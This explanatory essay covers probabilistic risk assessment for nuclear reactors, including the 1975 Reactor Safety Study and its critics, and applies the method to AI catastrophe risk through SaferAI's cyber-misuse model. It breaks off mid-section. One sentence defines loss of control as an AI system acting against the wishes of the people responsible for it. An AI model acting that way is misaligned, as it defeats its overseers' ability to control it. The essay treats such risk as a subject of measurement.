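# Lessons from Nuclear Risk Assessment for Estimating the Probability of AI Catastrophe

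## How the probability of a reactor accident is calculated

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex system is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. An analyst lists the sequences of events that could lead to failure, estimates the probability of each event, and combines the estimates. Engineers first applied the method to whole nuclear power plants in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, now uses it routinely. Some researchers make similar calculations to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe.

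The method exists because the probability of a very rare event can't be estimated by counting past cases. In the mid-1970s, no commercial reactor had melted down. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, pointed out that several hundred reactor-years without a meltdown set at best an upper bound on the probability. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.) The largest commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years. If the true frequency were one meltdown per 100 reactor-years, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time. The record was therefore evidence against a frequency much higher than one in 100, but it could not distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a million. Supporting a figure of one in a million in the same way would take about three million reactor-years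 without a meltdown.

Engineers had failure records for many of the parts, because pumps, valves and generators break down often enough, in reactors or in similar equipment elsewhere, for the failures to be counted. In probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), engineers attempt to estimate from those records the probability of an accident that nobody has seen.

### WASH-740 and the missing probability

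An earlier government study had estimated the consequences of a reactor accident but had not calculated its probability. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. It covered the worst accidents possible at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. The NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), reports its main finding in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. A sudden loss of cooling water, combined with failure of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property.

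That was an upper bound on harm. To estimate likelihood, the AEC polled experts and reported around one in a million per reactor-year, while conceding that nobody would ever know the exact value. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would lend credence to the idea that the probability could be known.

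The AEC tried again when it updated the study in the mid-1960s. A contractor working from limited operating data concluded that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 per year of operation, which would still allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second estimate, based on judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Wellock notes that even at the pessimistic end of that range, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs would have had perhaps one accident. AEC staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

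### Three questions

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), published a few years after the Reactor Safety Study, introduced the definition of risk that most nuclear analysts now use. It treats a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and its consequence, and the risk is the full list of triplets. WASH-740 had covered the first and third questions for one class of accident and relied on a poll for the second.

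Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence". It gives one expected death a year both for a hazard that kills one person every year and for one that has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, although few people would regard them as the same risk. They proposed instead a curve showing, for each level of harm, the probability of an accident at least that bad. An analyst builds the curve by sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst.

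Reactor analysts split this work into three levels. Level 1 covers accidents up to the point of core damage, and its main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor-year. Level 2 estimates how much radioactive material then escapes, and how quickly. Level 3 estimates the deaths, injuries and economic losses. The NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016), a public guide to the method, explains that the estimates become less precise from Level 1 to Level 3, because engineers know a plant's safety systems well but the harm to the public depends on factors such as wind direction. Most of the numbers that follow are core damage frequencies.

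### Event trees and fault trees

A Level 1 analysis begins with a list of initiating events. These are disturbances, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power, that could damage the core if nothing stopped them. For each one, the analyst estimates how often it occurs and draws an event tree. The tree starts at the initiating event and forks at each safeguard, with one branch for success and the other for failure. Each path through the tree is called a sequence, and some sequences end in core damage.

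To put a probability on a fork, the analyst needs to know how often that safeguard fails. To work this out, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backward from a failure, the "top event", to the smaller failures that could produce it. Bell Labs devised the technique in 1962 for the US ballistic missile program. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the NRC's textbook on the subject, describes two basic connections, or gates. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any one of its inputs occurs. For example, a valve is stuck shut if its hardware broke, someone closed it by mistake, or a test left it closed. An AND gate requires all of its inputs, so it would be used where a plant loses its on-site direct current only if both diesel generators and the battery fail.

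The analyst identifies the minimal cut sets from the finished fault tree. A cut set is a group of basic failures that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every failure in the group is needed. If a minimal cut set has only one member, that single failure defeats the whole safeguard.

The trees simplify what can happen in a reactor. Each fork allows only two outcomes, but as Lewis and colleagues observed, a real valve sometimes leaks without failing completely, and a fire may be small or large and may go out early or late. A complete tree for a reactor would also contain billions of paths, so analysts have to prune it. Vesely and colleagues warn that a fault tree includes only the faults the analyst considers most credible.

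### A worked example

Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid. It shuts down automatically, but the fuel goes on giving off heat, and the cooling pumps need power. The plant has two backup generators, either of which can run the pumps alone. If both fail, the operators can still save the core by connecting a cable from a neighboring plant in time. The numbers here are invented and round:

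- The grid connection fails 0.04 times per reactor-year, or once in 25 years.
- When called on, each generator's engine fails with probability 0.03.
- Each generator also has a fuel valve that someone has left closed after a test, with probability 0.02.
- If both generators are out, the operators fail to connect the cable in time with probability 0.1.

The fault tree's top event is "no power from the generators". An AND gate sits directly below it, since both generators must fail. Below that, each generator has an OR gate, since either a bad engine or a closed valve will stop a generator. This gives four minimal cut sets.

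| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both engines fail | 0.03 × 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Engine A fails, valve B is closed | 0.03 × 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Valve A is closed, engine B fails | 0.02 × 0.03 | 0.0006 |
| Both valves are closed | 0.02 × 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Total | | 0.0025 |

(Adding the four slightly overstates the answer, because two cut sets can occur at once. With numbers this small, analysts usually ignore the overlap.)

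The event tree now has three endings. In most cases at least one generator runs. Sometimes both fail and the operators connect the cable, which happens 0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.9 = 0.00009 times per reactor-year. In the remaining case everything fails:

0.04 × 0.0025 × 0.1 = 0.00001 per reactor-year

This is one core-damaging accident per 100,000 reactor-years. A full analysis would repeat the calculation for broken pipes, stuck valves and every other initiating event on the list. The core damage frequency would be the sum of the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.

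Analysts can also use the calculation to compare safety improvements. A checklist that eliminated closed valves would leave only the first cut set and reduce the result by 64%. Halving the operators' failure rate would reduce it by 50%. These comparisons hold even if the figure for grid failures is badly wrong, because it multiplies every case equally.

Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 is correct only if the failure of one engine doesn't change the chance that the other fails. The example assumes this independence throughout, but the assumption has to be tested. For instance, the last cut set treats the two closed valves as separate lapses, yet one technician with a faulty checklist could close both. Analysts call this common-cause failure, and it can make a real plant much less safe than calculated. The 0.1 for the operators also has to be their failure rate in a plant that has just lost all its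 power, which may be much higher than their failure rate in a drill.

### How sure is the number?

The inputs to a real analysis include failure counts from reactors and from similar machines in other industries, results from simplified models, and engineers' judgment where no data exist. Lewis and colleagues accepted the use of judgment in the Reactor Safety Study, provided that the analysts said where they had used it. They compared it to racetrack odds, which match the results very closely over the long run because the people who set them have seen so many races. They also noted that the study's experts had judged individual steps rather than the probability of a meltdown as a whole. They worried about steps that no one had any experience with, such as the bursting of a reactor's pressure vessel.

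The calculation involves two kinds of uncertainty. Even an analyst who knows that a generator fails in 5% of attempts to start it can't be sure whether it will start tonight, and more data on the failure rate won't help. The analyst may also be unsure whether the rate is really 5%, and more data do reduce that uncertainty. One failure in 20 tests and 50 failures in 1,000 tests both give an estimate of 5%, but a true rate of 10% is much less likely given the second record.

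Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. People ordinarily call both "probability", as in the example above. An analyst who separates them reports a probability distribution over frequencies, which is how reactor analysts most often express risk, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014). For example, the analyst says "I am 95% confident that the core damage frequency is below one in 10,000" instead of "the core damage frequency is one in 100,000".

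The Reactor Safety Study almost always used the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that people know to within a factor, as when an engineer says a failure rate is "about one in 1,000, give or take a factor of three". The median and the error factor are enough to describe it. The true frequency is as likely to be above the median as below it, and the error factor is the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. If the generator example has a median of one in 100,000 and an error factor of 10, there is a 5% chance that the true frequency is above one in 10,000 and a 5% chance that it is below one in a million.

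The mean, or average, of a lognormal distribution is always higher than its median, because a few very high values pull it up. How much higher depends on the error factor, EF:

σ = ln(EF) / 1.645

mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)

The mean is 1.25 times the median with an error factor of 3, 2.7 times with a factor of 10, and 8.5 times with a factor of 30. In the generator example, the mean is about 2.7 in 100,000. The mean is the figure to use for the chance of an accident next year, since it averages over all the frequencies that might be the true one. An analyst who becomes less certain but keeps the same median therefore raises the estimated probability of an accident.

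The Reactor Safety Study reported medians, and Lewis and colleagues found that some readers mistook them for means and so thought the study predicted fewer failures than it did. They added that some of the study's data did not look at all lognormal, but they doubted that the choice of distribution had put any estimate off by more than a factor of two or three.

### The same kind of question for AI

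AI developers and regulators also want the probability of an event that has no track record. Anyone estimating it has to combine estimates for several steps: whether a model can do something dangerous, whether anyone tries to use it that way, whether the safeguards hold, and how much harm follows. Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, their rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These mostly rely on capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do before the developer must add safeguards. For example, a developer might require tighter security once a model can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and size of the harm, such as by setting a maximum yearly chance of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. A developer can check a capability threshold by testing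 the model, but checking a risk threshold requires a calculation like the one for the generators, and for many of the steps the developer has no data comparable to a generator's test record.

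## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and why its numbers were disowned

By the early 1970s the AEC badly needed a probability to go with the deaths and damage estimated in WASH-740. An update it had kept private estimated even worse consequences, because newer reactors were larger and held more radioactive material. Wellock recounts that when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the update, the AEC refused but promised a new study. A federal court then ordered the agency to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews. The new Environmental Protection Agency was also pressing the AEC to justify leaving out the worst accidents as too improbable to matter.

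In March 1972 Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, met Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, to plan the study. Hanauer wondered whether the agency should dare to attempt it before knowing how. Rasmussen warned him to expect "a significant lack of precision." The AEC hired Rasmussen part-time as director and assigned Saul Levine, a staff member, to run the project day to day. Levine wanted a tool for regulators, but some of his superiors mainly wanted an answer to their critics. The general manager hoped the study would supersede WASH-740. James Ramey, a commissioner, added a section comparing reactor accidents with everyday risks such as driving and flying. That section became the executive summary, which caused much of the study's later trouble.

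### What the team did and found

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the NRC inherited when Congress broke up the AEC, took about 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team analyzed two plants in detail. Surry Unit 1 has a pressurized-water reactor, in which high pressure keeps the cooling water liquid, and Peach Bottom Unit 2 has a boiling-water reactor, in which the water boils inside the reactor vessel. Each was the largest plant of its type about to start operating.

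Rasmussen's team had planned to rely mainly on fault trees. These worked well for estimating the chance that one safety system would fail, but poorly for determining how several systems would interact during an accident, so the team used event trees to define the accident sequences. They then estimated the deaths and injuries from a meltdown for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

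The Reactor Safety Study's central result was a core melt frequency of about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. This is a median, although the executive summary doesn't label it as one and in one place gives it as the probability "on the average". For the 100 reactors the study expected by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The study put the uncertainty in its probabilities at a factor of 5 in either direction, giving a range of one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor-year.

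The finished study surprised even Rasmussen by putting the frequency of meltdowns 50 times higher than regulators had long assumed. They had put the chance of a meltdown at about one in a million, and in May 1973 Rasmussen had won the commissioners' final approval with a rough estimate of that size for a meltdown that seriously harmed public health. But the study also found that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. In the most likely case, the molten fuel would melt through the floor of the containment building, the soil would trap most of the radioactive material, and fewer than one person would die.

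The team also estimated the chance of much worse accidents. The right-hand column below comes from dividing its figures by the core melt frequency.

| Deaths soon after the accident | Probability per reactor-year | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |

The Reactor Safety Study compared these figures with other hazards in its executive summary. It concluded that events such as fires, explosions, dam failures and air crashes were about 10,000 times more likely than 100 reactors to kill large numbers of people. It put the yearly chance that one of those reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million, about the same as the chance that a meteor would kill that many by striking an American population center.

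Much of this reassurance depended on what would happen after a core melt. The operating record set an upper bound on the frequency of melts, but it contained no data for checking the claim that only one melt in 5,000 would kill 1,000 people.

### The calculations

The American Physical Society finished its own study of reactor safety six months before Rasmussen's final report came out, and *Nuclear reactor safety* (1975) summarized it in Physics Today. A dozen physicists, chemists and engineers, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found no reason for substantial short-term concern about reactors. But when they recalculated the long-term consequences using the radioactive releases and biological references in Rasmussen's 1974 draft, they got substantially larger figures. They lacked the resources to redo the probabilities. They wrote that they had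 no confidence in the absolute values of those probabilities, though they thought the trees could be useful for comparing one accident sequence with another.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear safety practice, challenged the final version of the study in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977). Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist and one of the group's founders, discussed this 200-page review by thirteen people in *Nuclear Reactors*, a January 1979 episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He credited the review with keeping the question of reactor safety alive. Kendall called the Reactor Safety Study's central numbers "technically bankrupt", but he argued only that the uncertainties were too large to rule out that reactors were unsafe. He added that this could not be proved and might not be true.

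In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. Bartel reports that the NRC offered him a technical review instead. It chose Lewis to lead a panel of seven, which included earlier critics and defenders of the study as well as people who had taken no part in the dispute.

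Lewis and colleagues found problems at nearly every stage of the calculation. Rasmussen's team had sometimes derived a whole probability distribution from a few data points. The reviewers accepted that analysts must use whatever data exist, but sparse data mean large uncertainties, which analysts have to carry through to the final result. The team had not always done this. It left out the uncertainties in some of its estimates of how the containment building might fail, for example. The reviewers were harshest about a calculation of the chance that several control rods would fail together, writing that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind".

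The reviewers also objected to a procedure called smoothing. The team had sorted possible releases of radioactivity into categories by size, then added to each category 10% of the probability of the categories on either side. If an improbable category was next to a probable one, the added amount could be far larger than the original probability. Smoothing had a small effect on the final result and made reactors look more dangerous. The reviewers still called the procedure "plain wrong", and remarked that it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate.

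A larger problem was that the team had studied two reactors, Surry and Peach Bottom, and applied the results to 98 others. It argued that this would probably overstate the risk, because the two designs dated from the mid-1960s and later plants had to meet stricter rules. That argument is reasonable for the average plant, but individual plants differed in ways that mattered. At Peach Bottom, an automatic device that switched off certain pumps cut the calculated probability of one type of core melt by a factor of 10. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that many reactors lacked the device in 1975 and some still lacked it in 1978. The team had added no uncertainty to cover such differences.

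The health estimates were open to similar objections. Rasmussen's team assumed that hospitals across the country would give careful supportive treatment to people with severe radiation exposure. With only minimal treatment, about three times as many would die. The reviewers thought the assumption plausible, but noted that nobody had planned such an effort well or shown that it would work.

The team assumed that radiation adds a fixed number of cancer cases. Some specialists thought that it multiplies the existing cancer rate, which would raise the estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 4. Lewis and colleagues could not settle the question, but they judged that an upper limit of five, or at most ten, times the study's figures would cover most of the scholarly disagreement about cancer at low dose rates. They attributed the study's narrower range partly to its choice of experts, who did not represent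 the full spread of opinion in their field.

### The presentation

The reviewers had great difficulty following any calculation through the report. The Reactor Safety Study often did not make clear which numbers came from measurements, which from models and which from judgment. This made it hard to check, and the reviewers considered checking by outside specialists the best way to ensure the quality of such a large study.

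The 1974 draft drew about 90 letters of comment. In one of them, *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, Muntzing, the AEC's own director of regulation, told Rasmussen that the regulatory staff considered parts of the consequence calculation optimistic but agreed that the risk was very low. The study team added an appendix responding to the comments, but Lewis and colleagues still called the peer review defective and found that the team had ignored or evaded some of the best criticisms.

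The reviewers also complained that people in the reactor safety debate had come to use the term "peer comment" for anything that anybody wrote, with or without expertise or evidence, so that responsible criticism got lost. Part of the NRC staff, they said, had meanwhile become defensive, or at worst had developed a "siege mentality". They conceded that it might be too much to ask people under both rational and irrational attack to tell the two apart, but thought it was in the NRC's interest to try. They said the staff should long ago have stopped defending the control-rod calculation.

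The executive summary also confused some readers, who mistook its medians for means. They were not far off, since with an error factor of 5 the study's figures implied a mean frequency of about one in 12,000. The reviewers attributed the confusion to poor explanation rather than poor statistics.

The summary's treatment of cancer was more misleading. Its graphs comparing reactors with other hazards counted only the people who would die soon after the accident. The summary gave cancers separately, as a yearly rate beside the normal rate. For an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year, the table showed 170 cancers a year in a population that would normally have 17,000. The increase looks small at 1%, but it would total about 5,000 cases over 30 years. For the worst accident in the study, the summary gave 3,300 early deaths and no total for cancer. *All About Meltdowns*,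 from CCNR, a Canadian group that campaigns on nuclear issues, lists 45,000 fatal cancers over 50 years from the full report. The team left delayed deaths out of the comparison because it lacked similar long-term figures for fires and air crashes. But delayed deaths make up more of the toll from radiation than from most of those hazards, so leaving them out favored reactors.

### Numbers as proof of safety

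Rasmussen's team wrote that it had not judged whether the risk was acceptable, and that a broader segment of society should decide. The NRC was less careful in its 1975 press release, which called the study "soundly based and impressive" and said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. Hendrie (1979), writing to Congress as the agency's chairman, enclosed a statement that quoted the release.

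Dixy Lee Ray, the last chairman of the AEC, had already told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Unlike poker odds, which anyone can calculate from the cards in the deck, the reactor figure depended on sparse data and many judgments.

The study also influenced legislation. The AEC had started it partly to advise Congress on whether to extend or change the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much nuclear companies must pay after an accident. Udall said supporters of the Act then cited the results as something close to an assurance that reactors were safe. Lewis and colleagues confirmed that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable, and said this should be discouraged.

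Kendall suspected that the AEC's need for a favorable answer had biased the result, consciously or not, though he did not accuse Rasmussen of dishonesty. The study's estimate of core melt frequency counts against that suspicion, because it was much higher than the AEC had expected. The suspicion is more plausible for the summary, because a commissioner who wanted to promote nuclear power had introduced its comparisons.

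### The Lewis group's verdict

Lewis and colleagues delivered their report in September 1978. They could not tell whether the study's core melt probability was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much.

The reviewers could not tell whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk, because they found errors in both directions and had no way to work out which were larger. Rasmussen's team had given operators little credit for improvising during an accident and had often picked cautious values out of regulatory habit, which made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team had also treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed some accidents altogether, which made reactors look safer. The reviewers were sure that the study's uncertainty factor of 5 was too small, but they did not have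 time to calculate a replacement.

Wider error bands also raise the mean, even if the median was right. If the true error factor was 30, for example, a median of one in 20,000 would imply a mean of about one in 2,400, about five times the mean for an error factor of 5.

The panel judged the method much more favorably. It found the combination of fault trees and event trees sound, called the study a pioneering step, and recommended that the NRC use such analysis more widely and adopt it faster. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, dissented in part. He doubted that anyone could apply the method well enough to be highly confident that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience. The other members thought the method could give useful estimates where there were adequate data or enough expertise for credible judgments. Where the data were poor, they preferred upper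 and lower bounds to a single number.

### The utilities' reply

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, published a reply written by Science Applications, Inc., a company that had helped to analyze the data and quantify the trees for the original study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study's results were too optimistic by a factor of less than 4, if at all. It judged that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, which would put the mean core melt frequency at about one in 150,000 per reactor-year.

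But it also concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13, conceding the one point Lewis's group had been certain about. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) later maintained that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated". That is hard to reconcile with a factor of 13, unless nearly all the missing uncertainty was on the low side, where reactors would be safer than the study had estimated.

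If the factor of 4 is right, Lewis's group was too cautious in saying that it could not tell whether the study's estimates were too high or too low. The 1981 article based its case on the operating record, including that of commercial reactors worldwide and US Navy reactors. Lewis's group gave figures that allow a rough check. It cited 659 reactor-years of American and foreign commercial experience and about 2,000 in the Navy, but questioned whether naval experience applied to commercial plants.

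If the true frequency were four times the study's median, or one in 5,000, the chance of seeing no melts in 2,659 reactor-years would be about 59%, so a record without melts would be only weak evidence against that frequency. Ruling it out with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 reactor-years without a melt. With the same confidence, the combined record of about 2,700 reactor-years could rule out only frequencies more than about 22 times the study's median, or about 90 times if the naval reactors are left out. Three Mile Island had also had a partial melt by the time the 1981 article appeared.

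Any tighter limit has to come from calculation, and the two sides disagreed about the calculations. EPRI's reply gives some reason to think the study was more likely pessimistic than optimistic, but the operating record cannot establish the factor of 4.

### The NRC withdraws its support

In a policy statement on January 18, 1979, the NRC accepted the Lewis group's findings and withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It said it did not consider the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. It also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation, as long as the staff took account of the reviewers' reservations.

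In instructions that Hendrie enclosed with the statement, the commissioners told the staff how to treat the numbers:

- The staff could compare reactors with other hazards only if they stated the wide uncertainty and noted how hard it is to be confident in a probability far below what experience can confirm.
- They could rank accident sequences by importance, provided that the sequences were similar enough for poor data not to invalidate the comparison.
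- They could not estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail unless they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a cautious analysis.
- They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

The commissioners also ordered a search for licensing decisions that had relied on the study. From then on, anyone who requested a copy would receive the Lewis report with it.

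People interpreted the statement very differently. According to Bartel, the headline in *The New York Times* was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". On television, Kendall said that the NRC had repudiated the study's central findings. John Taylor, who ran the reactor division of Westinghouse, a major manufacturer, said that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and would use the techniques more effectively. Kendall was right about the overall risk estimate, and Taylor about the method. NRC staff seem to have taken the statement mainly as a repudiation. *The Reactor Safety Study: The Birth, Death and Rebirth of PRA*, an NRC publication, quotes Tom Murley, later a senior official there, who recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

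### What survived

The study's most useful findings did not depend on the one in 20,000 estimate. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes, which would drain the reactor quickly. Rasmussen's team found that other accidents contributed more to the risk, including small pipe breaks, human errors, and transients, which are disturbances such as a loss of outside power that require the reactor to shut down. Lewis and colleagues accepted this ranking and criticized the NRC for doing too little to reflect it in its research and rules. Levine had begun to compare the NRC's regulations with the study's results, and found some of them too strict and others inadequate.

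The study also led directly to at least one repair. It found that the largest contributor to the pressurized-water reactor's core melt probability was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. The reviewers reported that by 1978 the problem had been dealt with in the reactors that had it. The valve was worth fixing whether the plant would otherwise melt down once in 20,000 years or once in 2,000.

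An absolute estimate is the probability of an accident, such as one in 20,000 per reactor-year, while a relative estimate is a ranking or a ratio, such as the finding that small pipe breaks contribute more to the risk than large ones.

Relative estimates are often more reliable than absolute ones because an error that affects every case equally, such as a wrong figure for grid failures in the generator example, cancels out in the comparison. But an error that affects only one accident can change the ranking. Suppose analysts estimate the frequency of one accident at four in 100,000 and of another at one in 100,000. If the second is really ten times as frequent as they thought, it is more likely than the first.

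A ranking is therefore only as reliable as the analysis of the items near the bottom. Rasmussen's team had concluded that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, and in March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had disabled several safety systems at once.

A ranking also isn't enough for some decisions. An engineer choosing between two backup pumps needs only a relative estimate, but a government deciding whether to allow reactors near a city needs an absolute one. So does an AI developer that wants to show its model meets a risk threshold.

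The comparison with meteors was an absolute estimate in this sense, although it looks like a relative one. The reactor and meteor figures came from separate calculations with almost nothing in common, so no matching error in the meteor figure would cancel an error in the reactor figure. The comparison could therefore be no more accurate than the absolute estimate of reactor risk.

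## How catastrophic AI risk is estimated step by step

Methods for estimating the absolute level of AI risk are recent. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues noted in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that other industries have a large literature on managing risk, but that researchers have so far applied little of it to the most capable AI systems.

An AI risk model is a calculation that traces the steps from an AI system's capability to a harm and puts a number on each step. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published one of the first detailed methods for building such models in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to cyberattacks. The team started with cyberattacks because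 AI was already making them worse and their damage is relatively easy to measure. It also intends the method for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

### From a scenario to a set of numbers

The analysts first choose which attacks to model. They sort attacks by attacker, target and method. They rank attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute, which runs from hobbyist hackers to the most capable states. Combining these categories can give 560 scenarios. The cyber study kept the nine that had been common in the past, were realistic and seemed likely to change with AI. They include phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites, and espionage by states. These nine cover only part of cyber risk, so their results don't add up to the total.

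In the second step, the analysts split each scenario into four parameters: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They break down the chance of success by the steps an attacker has to complete. The cyber study took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups hacking methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it. The analysts combine the steps as in a fault tree, making each step's probability conditional on the success of the earlier ones.

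Analysts must judge how finely to split a scenario. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and they show which step holds attackers back. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts answering narrow questions may each imagine a different attack, so their combined answers may describe an attack that could not happen.

The third step is to estimate every parameter for attackers who get no real help from AI. The analysts use crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, mostly from before criminals had widely adopted AI. These data are sparse because attackers publish little and victims often don't disclose attacks, so a cybersecurity specialist reviews each baseline estimate. SaferAI tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The test suggests that a reviewer would notice a large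 mistake, but it can't rule out errors that the reviewer and the analysts share.

With a baseline, the analysts can calculate uplift, which is how much AI increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, has no such baseline. That risk is zero without AI, so the analysts can't express it as a multiple of an earlier risk and have to estimate it in absolute terms.

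The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that analysts can link to the parameters. SaferAI uses benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and allow comparisons between systems. Trials of people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon go out of date. The cyber study kept two of about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each puzzle roughly measures its difficulty. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people for finding them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

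In the fifth step, experts translate benchmark results into parameters. The analysts ask them to imagine that a particular task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. The experts estimate, for example, the chance that criminals with full access to that system could write the malware they need. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. The analysts repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty to obtain a curve, which gives a value for any benchmark score, including scores that no system has reached yet.

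This takes a lot of work. For the scenario of ransomware against small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten parameters at five levels of difficulty. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated uplift for that scenario only. For the other eight, the team relied on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different specialists.

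### A worked example

Suppose that analysts want to know how AI changes the damage from one kind of ransomware attack. The numbers here are invented.

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 14% |
| Attempts per gang per year | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 32% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 37% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.25 million | 1.25 | 17% |
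| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $180 million | 3.6 | 100% |

The 5% chance of success is the product of the probabilities of four steps: getting into the network (0.5), spreading through it (0.5), avoiding detection (0.4) and locking the files (0.5). AI raises the probability of getting in to 0.64 and of avoiding detection to 0.5, which raises the overall chance of success to 8%.

The expected damage rises to 3.6 times the baseline, even though no parameter doubles. The last column gives each parameter a share of the increase proportional to the logarithm of its multiplier. The cyber study uses the same calculation to show what drives its results.

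The example uses one value for each parameter, but the experts gave ranges. The sixth step carries those ranges through to the result with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random inputs. Each time, a computer draws a value for every parameter, favoring the values the experts consider more likely, and multiplies them. One draw might be 45 gangs, 25 attempts each, a 6% chance of success and $0.9 million in damage per success, for a total of $61 million a year. Another might be 90 gangs, 40 attempts each, a 12% chance of success and $3 million per success, for a total of $1.3 billion. If 400 out of 10,000 draws exceed $1 billion, the analysts report a 4% probability that the expected annual damage is more than $1 billion.

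That 4% describes uncertainty about the average year, because Murray and colleagues vary the parameters from draw to draw but don't simulate good and bad years. An average of $180 million could come from steady losses or from one enormous attack every few decades. Kaplan and Garrick objected to multiplying probability by consequence because it hides this difference. Rare, extreme losses matter most in an estimate of catastrophic risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates the risk where such losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modeling them separately.

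### What the cyber study found

The cyber study compared three levels of AI: none, the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The 2025 systems solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks.

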